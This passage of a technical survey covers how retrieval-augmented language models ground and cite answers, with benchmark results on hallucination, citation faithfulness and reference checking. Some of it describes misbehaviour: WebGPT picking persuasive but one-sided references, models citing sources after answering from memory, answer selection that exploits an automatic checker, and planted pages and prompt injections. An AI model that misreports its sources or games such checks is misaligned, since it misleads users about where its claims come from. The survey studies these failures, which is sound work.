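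The passages that a system retrieves don't necessarily account for its answer, so reading them may not show where the answer came from. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Google questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first word of the title, but no passage had much influence on the rest. When the researchers gave the language model the opening words without any passages, it completed the title from memory.

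### Early evidence from conversation

Shuster and colleagues were among the first to measure hallucination with and without retrieval. They had chatbots, all based on the small language model BART, discuss topics absent from their training conversations. Human judges read 100 replies from each chatbot, each with the retrieved passage most similar to it, and marked whether any part of the reply was false.

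| System | Passages | Replies with a hallucination | Replies judged engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Formula with one passage per answer | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| Formula with one passage per token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| Formula with one passage per token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| All passages combined before writing | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| All passages combined before writing | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

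Without retrieval, the chatbot wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it correctly gave his birth year as 1977.

The drop from 68.2% to below 10% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100 replies, although the judges were researchers from the same laboratory. It shows how much retrieval helped a weak model in 2021. Current models recall far more, so they have less to gain from retrieval on well-known subjects. The rise in hallucination with 25 passages may still be relevant, because a longer list is more likely to include the right passage but also contains more text that can mislead the model.

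### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

A passage about the 1902 storm is relevant to the Skerrow Point lighthouse but doesn't establish who designed the lighthouse. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates relevance from sufficiency. A context is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. In one of the paper's examples, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

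The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. The leaflet with the misprint is sufficient for answering when the lighthouse opened, even though the year it gives, 1874, is wrong. The label can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody has the right answer to compare with. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or not, and its labels agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

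In Musique, a standard test whose questions require facts from several passages, 55.4% of the contexts were labeled insufficient, even though the test itself supplies the passages. Many wrong answers on such a test are therefore due to the supplied material rather than the model.

The models also made mistakes of their own. When the context was sufficient, they usually answered correctly, but their remaining answers were more often wrong than abstentions. When it was insufficient, they still often answered. Adding passages made them abstain less overall:

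| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that any passage, useful or not, makes a model more confident.

Having the system refuse whenever the context is insufficient would prevent some errors but also discard many right answers. The larger models answered correctly in 35–62% of those cases. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from what the models had already learned in training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined one missing link from the passages with what the model had already learned.

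They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether an answer was wrong, and the system abstained when that risk was too high. In one test, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, the combined method was over 5 points more accurate than confidence alone. For the smaller Gemma 27B on Musique, it was no more accurate than confidence alone, but that model got only 18.4% right to begin with.

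### When search results conflict

Pham and colleagues wrote a hard set of questions that test whether search finds what a model needs. Some require the model to count items across several pages or use sources in other languages, and a few contain a false assumption. For the hardest 111, the researchers revised each question until several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in all 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search. Those models therefore scored zero because of how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-5, which was not used in the selection, answered 43.2% of the 111 correctly with search.

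Search results can make a model less accurate. On the full set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 22.4% right from memory but only 11.0% when the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt. Its accuracy fell most on facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, and rose slightly on facts that change within a year, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Evidently the search results often caused the model to get questions wrong that it could answer from memory, and supplied few new facts.

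The way a model receives search results also affects its score. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with ChatGPT's search, but fell to 14.6% when search results were pasted into its prompt. Pham and colleagues conclude that training a model to search works better than adding results to its prompt.

Another test separated reading from retrieval by giving models only the pages that supported the answer. GPT-4.1's score rose to 48.0%, so it could use the right pages much more often than it could find them, but it still failed on more than half of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 reached 49.2% and o3-mini 56.7%.

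These results qualify the premise that reading is easier than recall. The premise holds well for simple facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, did far better with the right Wikipedia passage than from memory. But answering Pham and colleagues' questions takes much more than finding a sentence. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 of them, with 15 minutes for each. They averaged 38.8% with unrestricted use of Google, and 50.4% when they were then given five pages, one with the right answer and four that were misleading or conflicted with it.

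Pham and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve results, and suggested that it may make a model more susceptible to misleading pages. On the 111 hardest questions, o3 answered 13 correctly at low effort (11.7%), 19 at medium (17.1%) and 16 at high (14.4%), so the apparent decline from medium to high effort is only three questions.

### Answers confined to a supplied document

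One of Cheng and colleagues' tests involves no search. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it has 1,719 tasks, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as for a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim or if it is evasive, for example if it explains a fall in revenue by saying only that the company "faced challenges".

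The latest published scores are from December 2025, before the current generation of models. The table compares this test with Cheng and colleagues' tests of memory and search.

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% |
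| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The columns use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores in two columns doesn't measure the effect of adding search or a document. But the rankings show that answering from memory, with search, and from a supplied document are separate skills. Claude 4.5 Opus was far behind the others from memory but close to most of them with search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and 35% fewer from memory. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower on supplied documents.

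It would be wrong to conclude that even the best model misrepresents a quarter of the documents it reads, because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and their published figures imply these counts:

| Judge | Grounded answers it rejected | Ungrounded answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

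If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a model with perfectly grounded answers would score only about 78%, not far above the top score of 74.2%. But the rates must differ between models, unless the judges disqualified many of o3's answers as evasive, because o3 scored below the roughly 42% that these rates imply for a model with no grounded answers. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models misreport a document.

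These scores also can't be compared with older ones, because different models now judge the answers, although the tasks have not changed. The top score when the test came out in December 2024 was 83.6%.

### Which stage to improve

Errors in retrieval and reading add up. Suppose the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then reads it correctly 95% of the time. When the search fails, the model answers wrongly in 60% of cases and abstains in the rest. If every misreading also produces a wrong answer, the model answers 10.5% of questions wrongly, 6% because the search failed and 4.5% because it misread the passage.

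- Right: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%
- Wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 4.5% + 6% = 10.5%
- Abstained: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

More than half of the wrong answers come from the one question in ten where the search failed. The next table shows the effect of halving the failures at each stage.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 10.5% | 4% |
| The search misses 5% of passages instead of 10% | 90.25% | 7.75% | 2% |
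| The model misreads 2.5% of passages instead of 5% | 87.75% | 8.25% | 4% |
| The model guesses wrongly after 30% of failed searches instead of 60% | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7% |

Improving search increases the number of right answers the most, while improving abstention removes slightly more wrong ones. If each improvement took the same effort, improving search would be the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as a right one did good.

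The priority changes with other inputs. If the search found 99% of passages but the model read only 90% of them correctly, 10.5% of answers would again be wrong. Misreading would account for 9.9 of those 10.5 points, and even a perfect search would only lower the error rate to 10%. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall error rate which stage to fix. Labels like those from Joren and colleagues help by separating errors made with sufficient context from errors made without it.

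Questions that need several facts are harder. If a question needs three passages and the system has a 90% chance of finding each, it finds all three 73% of the time. With the other rates unchanged, 69% of answers would be right and 20% wrong. An agent that notices that a passage is missing and searches again can recover some of this loss.

The calculation leaves out correct answers that follow a failed search, although Joren and colleagues found many. It also treats the stages as independent, but an obscure passage may be both hard to find and hard to interpret.

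### Poor, outdated and planted sources

The calculation counts a faithful copy of a false passage as a right answer. If 2% of the passages the system finds and reads correctly are false, 1.7 of the 85.5 points are errors.

Lewis and colleagues' retrieval probability depends only on how well a passage matches the question, not on whether the passage is true or recent. Someone who wants to plant a falsehood can exploit this by writing a page that closely matches a likely question. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation, but these can be manipulated too. The model may not catch a false page that the search returns. Pham and colleagues cite research in which models gave more weight to how relevant a page seemed than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references.

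Outdated pages are a more ordinary problem. One of Shuster and colleagues' chatbots described Thierry Henry as the current manager of the football club Monaco, a job he held when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but had since left. The owner of a private collection can correct or delete an outdated page, while a developer who relies on the open web can only exclude the site or favour newer pages.

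Some bad text in the context comes from the system's own software. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. A bug saved a web server's error message where the assistant expected news, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant's automated tests missed the error because every program had run and produced fluent text. Of the 22 hidden failures Wu documented in this one system, four involved a model turning error messages or other stray text into a false report. Wu's main remedy was to filter out such text before it reached the context.

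## How models cite sources, and how citations are checked

If the tourist office's system answers "Agnes Holm designed it" without a citation, a visitor who doubts the answer has to read every leaflet the search returned. With attribution, the visitor has to read only the leaflet cited for it.

### An easier question than whether a statement is true

Citations let readers check whether a source supports a statement instead of whether the statement is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in *WebGPT*, which describes a system OpenAI built on GPT-3 that searched the web and gave references with its answers. Judging an arbitrary claim can take expertise and independent research, while judging whether a passage supports it mostly takes careful reading. Clear instructions are also easier to write for judging support, so raters agree more often, which makes their ratings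 more useful for training.

Rashkin and colleagues call a statement s attributable to identified sources (AIS) if the system supplies specific parts of a collection, such as paragraphs, as the source P, and s passes their "According to P, s" test.

A rater also has to understand a statement before checking it against the source. "He was 25 years old" identifies neither the person nor the date, so the rater fills them in from the conversation: George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Some cases remain debatable. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions.

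A false statement, such as the leaflet's misprinted date, can still meet the definition because Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures.

A reference can also be one-sided. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's training encouraged it to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers present this as a failure caused by unreliable sources. They add that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people may rely too much on those answers.

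### Citing while writing

WebGPT used a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages. If the quoted words were on the page, the software saved them with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved extracts and wrote an answer with numbered citations. The software ensured that the extracts were real, but the model chose where to cite each one.

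WebGPT learned to do this from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a scoring model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

A link to a whole web page can leave the reader with a lot to search through. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which followed each answer with a document title and an exact quotation. When asked a question about Scooby-Doo, it answered "A Great Dane dog" and quoted the Wikipedia sentence that mentions the breed.

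After a short round of fine-tuning, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The developers removed the remaining copying errors by allowing only text that matches the source document exactly inside quotations. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still choose a real one that is irrelevant or misleading out of context.

Menick and colleagues therefore asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and used the ratings in training. GopherCite's answers met both conditions for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions in which it had the least confidence, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Raters also had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, which AIS does not require. The researchers still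 found that the model could select misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources.

### Finding sources afterwards

Software can also look for sources after a model has finished writing. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. The software sends each question to Google, divides the top five pages into four-sentence snippets, and keeps the most relevant one.
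3. The language model checks whether the snippet and the text imply the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the snippet, changing as little else as possible.
5. The software attaches up to five snippets that together cover as many of the questions as possible.

One example in RARR's prompts is a text claiming that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, so the edit changes only that figure.

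This works on the output of any model. But an editor could make every sentence attributable by replacing the whole text with a retrieved document, so Gao, Dai and colleagues also measure how much of the original text is kept. Their score is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the original length, with a minimum of zero. The score is also zero if the edit changes the intent of the text.

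The method depends on the accuracy of its search results. Because it keeps only one snippet per question, an inaccurate web page could cause it to replace a true statement with a false one and attach a citation that supports the error.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. ALCE reports two main figures for citations:

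- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation counts only if its sentence is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

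Suppose the tourist office's system gives a three-sentence answer with four citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes Holm designed the lighthouse. | [1] supports it; [2] adds nothing | Yes | [1] |
| A storm wrecked the lamp room in 1902. | [3] supports it | Yes | [3] |
| Holm's fee was £400. | [4] does not support it | No | None |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because two of the three sentences have full support. Precision is 2/4, or 50%, because two of the four citations count. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two figures in a citation F1 score, their harmonic mean:

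F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 / (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, or about 57%

ALCE doesn't penalise repetition, so if [2] also named Holm as the designer, it would count too. However, the rule can give the wrong result for passages that support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence gives both the designer and the opening date and cites three passages. Two of them give only the designer and the third gives only the date. Removing either of the first two leaves the sentence fully supported, so the rule marks both as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

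High citation scores also don't guarantee a good answer. A system that copied the top search result word for word and cited it would score almost perfectly, so ALCE also measures fluency and how much of the expected answer the response contains. Truth has to be measured separately too. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports both the share of claims that are factual and the share of sentences that the citations support.

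Gao, Yen and colleagues used ALCE to compare two ways of citing sources. In one, a 2023 version of ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

| Type of question | Expected content: while writing → afterwards | Citation recall: while writing → afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 40.4% → 38.3% | 73.6% → 26.7% |
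| Questions that need a list | 20.8% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 10.0% |
| Questions asking how or why | 12.0% → 18.6% | 51.1% → 15.5% |

Answers from memory had more of the expected content on two of the three sets, but their citations were much worse. Many of these answers were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage, which made it hard to match them to a source. The result is weak evidence about RARR, because the software in this test didn't write a search for each claim or edit the text to fit what it found.

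### Correct citations that don't show where the answer came from

Suppose the model remembers from training that Holm designed the lighthouse, writes her name, and then cites the leaflet. The citation is correct because the leaflet supports the statement, but the answer didn't come from the leaflet. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation unfaithful. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that supports the answer.

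A visitor who only wants to confirm the designer's name loses nothing if the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and it can be hard to judge whether they support a statement. Faithfulness also matters to people who maintain the documents, because correcting a leaflet may not change an answer that the model gave from memory.

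According to Wallat and colleagues, methods that look for sources after the answer is finished are unfaithful by design. A model that cites as it writes may be faithful, but is not guaranteed to be. GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues say they did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no reason to cite that document. But when the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but not cited in the first answer, 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else, and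 12% if the researchers had picked it at random.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and adds a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

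Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that the planted words came from, because the control showed that counting citations anywhere in the answer could mislead. When they planted the words in a document that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that document somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. Without the planted words, it did so 100% of the time.

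For relevant documents that it hadn't cited before, the model moved its citation to the altered document in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Across the three sets, this happened in 145 of 1,123 cases, or about 13%, slightly below the "one in seven" that Khan and Bhuyan report. On a fourth set, based on other web text, the rate was only 2.9%. The rate depends on the material, so one figure can't describe how a model behaves on all of it. The difference from Command R+'s 57% is hard to interpret because the two experiments used different models, prompts and ways of counting.

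These tests show that a model's choice of citation can depend on matching words. They don't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and made a mistake only when adding the citation. Khan and Bhuyan concede that it could be somewhat reasonable for a model told to answer from the passages to cite one that now contains words from its answer. But "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify a role, so the new citation is still a poor one.

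### Rewarding better citations

GopherCite's training relied on people to judge whether the evidence supported each answer, which is slow and expensive. Automatic scoring is cheaper, but optimising for the score can exaggerate the improvement. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the ambiguous factual questions, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the automatic measure but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human raters. On the how and why questions, the gains were closer, at 10.2 points by the automatic measure and 8.9 according to human raters. Selecting answers by the automatic checker's score improved the citations, but it also favoured answers that the checker wrongly approved.

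Rewarding correct answers might also improve citations as a side effect. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents from 2025. Each agent's developers started from the same Qwen model and used reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search.

Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations to the altered documents about as often as the original model did when given the same five passages. R-Search did so more often on all four sets of questions, but the difference was statistically significant only on the web text (5.9%, compared with 2.9% for the original model). The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. The agents also couldn't run their own searches, as they had been trained to do. Khan and Bhuyan cite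 Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch doesn't always match their searches, the information they retrieve or their answers.

The result is unsurprising, since a model that gives the right answer with the wrong citation earns the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training to penalize citations that follow planted words, but they haven't tried it. This would target unfaithful citations directly and wouldn't need a second model as a judge. A model might still learn to ignore planted words without becoming more faithful in general.

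### Removing passages to see what changes the answer

Researchers can find out what an answer depended on without asking the model for citations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the context and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. The paper distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads the leaflet and answers that Peter Vance designed the lighthouse, no sentence supports the answer, but a contributive method should point to the sentence about Vance rebuilding the lamp room, which would help explain the mistake.

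Testing every sentence separately would take one run of the model per sentence. ContextCite usually needs fewer:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences and calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer from those alone. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value instead of being limited to the range from 0 to 1.
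4. Fit the formula below, using a method that sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

Here v_j is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is a constant. The weight w_j is the sentence's score.

Suppose the model assigns "Agnes Holm" a probability of 0.95 when the context includes the sentence that names her and 0.10 when it doesn't. The log-odds are 2.94 and −2.20, so the sentence's score is the difference, about 5.1. If the probability without the sentence were 0.94, the score would be only about 0.2, which suggests that the model could have answered from memory or from another sentence.

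Random subsets also help when two leaflets contain the same fact. Removing only one may not change the answer, but some subsets will leave out both. It is harder to deal with a fact that the model has also memorized, because deleting the leaflet may barely affect the answer even if the model did use it. ContextCite therefore measures how much the answer depended on a passage, which is close to faithfulness but not quite the same.

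Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 subsets, it found the sentences that mattered as well as or better than methods based on attention weights, text similarity or gradients (how sensitive the answer's probability is to each part of the input). Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Llama judged whether its own answers were correct more accurately when the researchers gave it only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole context. The scores also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. In more than 95% of the successful attacks, the injected text had the highest score.

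Tang and colleagues tested a method that traces back through a conversation turn by turn until it reaches text from the user or the developer. From a tool result, it goes back to the model's request for that tool. The method needs only a transcript, so a small open model can trace a conversation produced by GPT-4.1. The scores then describe how the small model reads the transcript, not how GPT-4.1 read it, although they found that the method helped whether or not the model doing the tracing had produced the conversation.

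### How reliable the automatic checkers are

Checking for content failures requires a judgement about meaning. ALCE's checker agreed with human raters on 85.1% of its decisions about whether a sentence had full support, and on 77.6% of those about individual citations. At 85% agreement, a human rater would dispute one or two of the checker's verdicts on a ten-sentence answer. The checker's average scores were much closer to the human ones, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. They were within about two points when nobody had used the automatic score to select answers. The checker was therefore better suited to comparing systems than to checking a particular citation.

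Checking for reference failures looks simpler, because a program can search for the cited work. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well checkers do this. Their benchmark has 2,526 references to academic papers, including real ones and 14 types of bad ones, such as invented papers, swapped authors and titles with a word or two changed. The table gives results for its largest public set. The last column is a calculation from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are bad:

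share of flags that are right = 0.02 × caught / (0.02 × caught + 0.98 × wrongly flagged)

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
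| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

If 20 of 1,000 references were bad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 158 good ones. Somebody would have to check all 176 before accusing an author of inventing a source. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv in August 2025 were invented. If the share of bad references were that low, even the last checker in the table would be wrong in about nine of every ten flags.

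Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references, but it still flagged nearly half of the good ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and real papers are often missing from one database or another. The last checker in the table avoids much of this problem by using bibtex-updater, a program that compares references with databases using fixed rules, to handle the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results, both alone and combined with the language model, as an upper limit.

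Many language models also treat unfamiliar papers as fake. On a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the real ones as fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, did no worse than usual on these papers, but they may have seen them in training.

The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. If a real paper listed with the wrong conference or authors doesn't count, flagging it is a false positive, and bibtex-updater alone does better than the combination.

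All these tools check only bibliographic details, so they would miss a content failure such as citing the lighthouse leaflet for Holm's £400 fee.

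## How well grounded and cited answers hold up in tests

HalluHard, a benchmark published by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, uses an automatic judge that reads the cited sources, so it can catch content failures such as the invented £400 fee. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation.

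The researchers used 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from every answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. The judge searches the web for the source cited for each claim, retrieves the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim. In programming, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if any installation step, import or function call is faulty. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, of answers that failed.

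| Model | Average | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |

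Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate, but more than 90% of the improvement came from research and medicine. With search, Claude did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the table is better evidence of search's effect than of how often current models fail.

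### Which failures search removes

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. Their content figures include nearly all the reference failures, presumably because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. The last column here is the total minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

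| Model | All failures | Reference failures | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the reference failures in both models. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. As a share of all GPT-5.2's claims, those with a real but unsupportive source hardly changed, because many more claims now cited a real source.

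Fan and colleagues suggest that reference failures are rarer than content failures because paper titles appear in many places on the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could, so a model may have cited the right paper after reading only an abstract or a search snippet.

The choice of sources probably explains part of the difference between the two models. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and state their facts plainly, so citing them can partly explain a low failure rate. A specialist might still prefer the papers.

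In the three subjects that require citations, failures became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, failures became less common in later turns because users' requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

More reasoning reduced failures less consistently than search did. On the legal questions, without search, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest effort, but medium effort did worse than low. Opus's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every effort level, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073 as effort increased. If the failure rate doesn't change, an answer that makes more claims will contain more errors.

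Models still have difficulty with obscure facts about real things. In an additional test of 350 short questions, they were more likely to decline when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about little-known real ones. This fits the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude, where a familiar name can switch off a default refusal.

### Legal and medical answers

Fan and colleagues tested models through developer APIs. Finished products may do better, especially if they search a collection that experts maintain. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised the linked citations in its AI tool as "hallucination-free".

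Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI legal research tools in 2024 with just over 200 questions. Some came from bar exams, some concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and some contained a false assumption. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, answering without documents, on 43%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were refusals or lacked a supporting source. Hallucinations therefore made up over two fifths of its remaining answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately.

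Some of the errors concerned real law. Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a statement they don't contain. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. Checking the citation may not reveal an outdated test, because the overruled judgment still contains it, so the lawyer also has to check how later courts treated that judgment.

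In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, an automatic checker they built for medical citations. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions, split the answers into statements, and compared the statements with the cited sources, about 58,000 pairs in all. The checker's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

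Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. Sources sometimes contradicted the statements they were meant to back up. A patient may be unable to notice a problem with an unsupported dose or drug interaction without reading the source.

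### News answers

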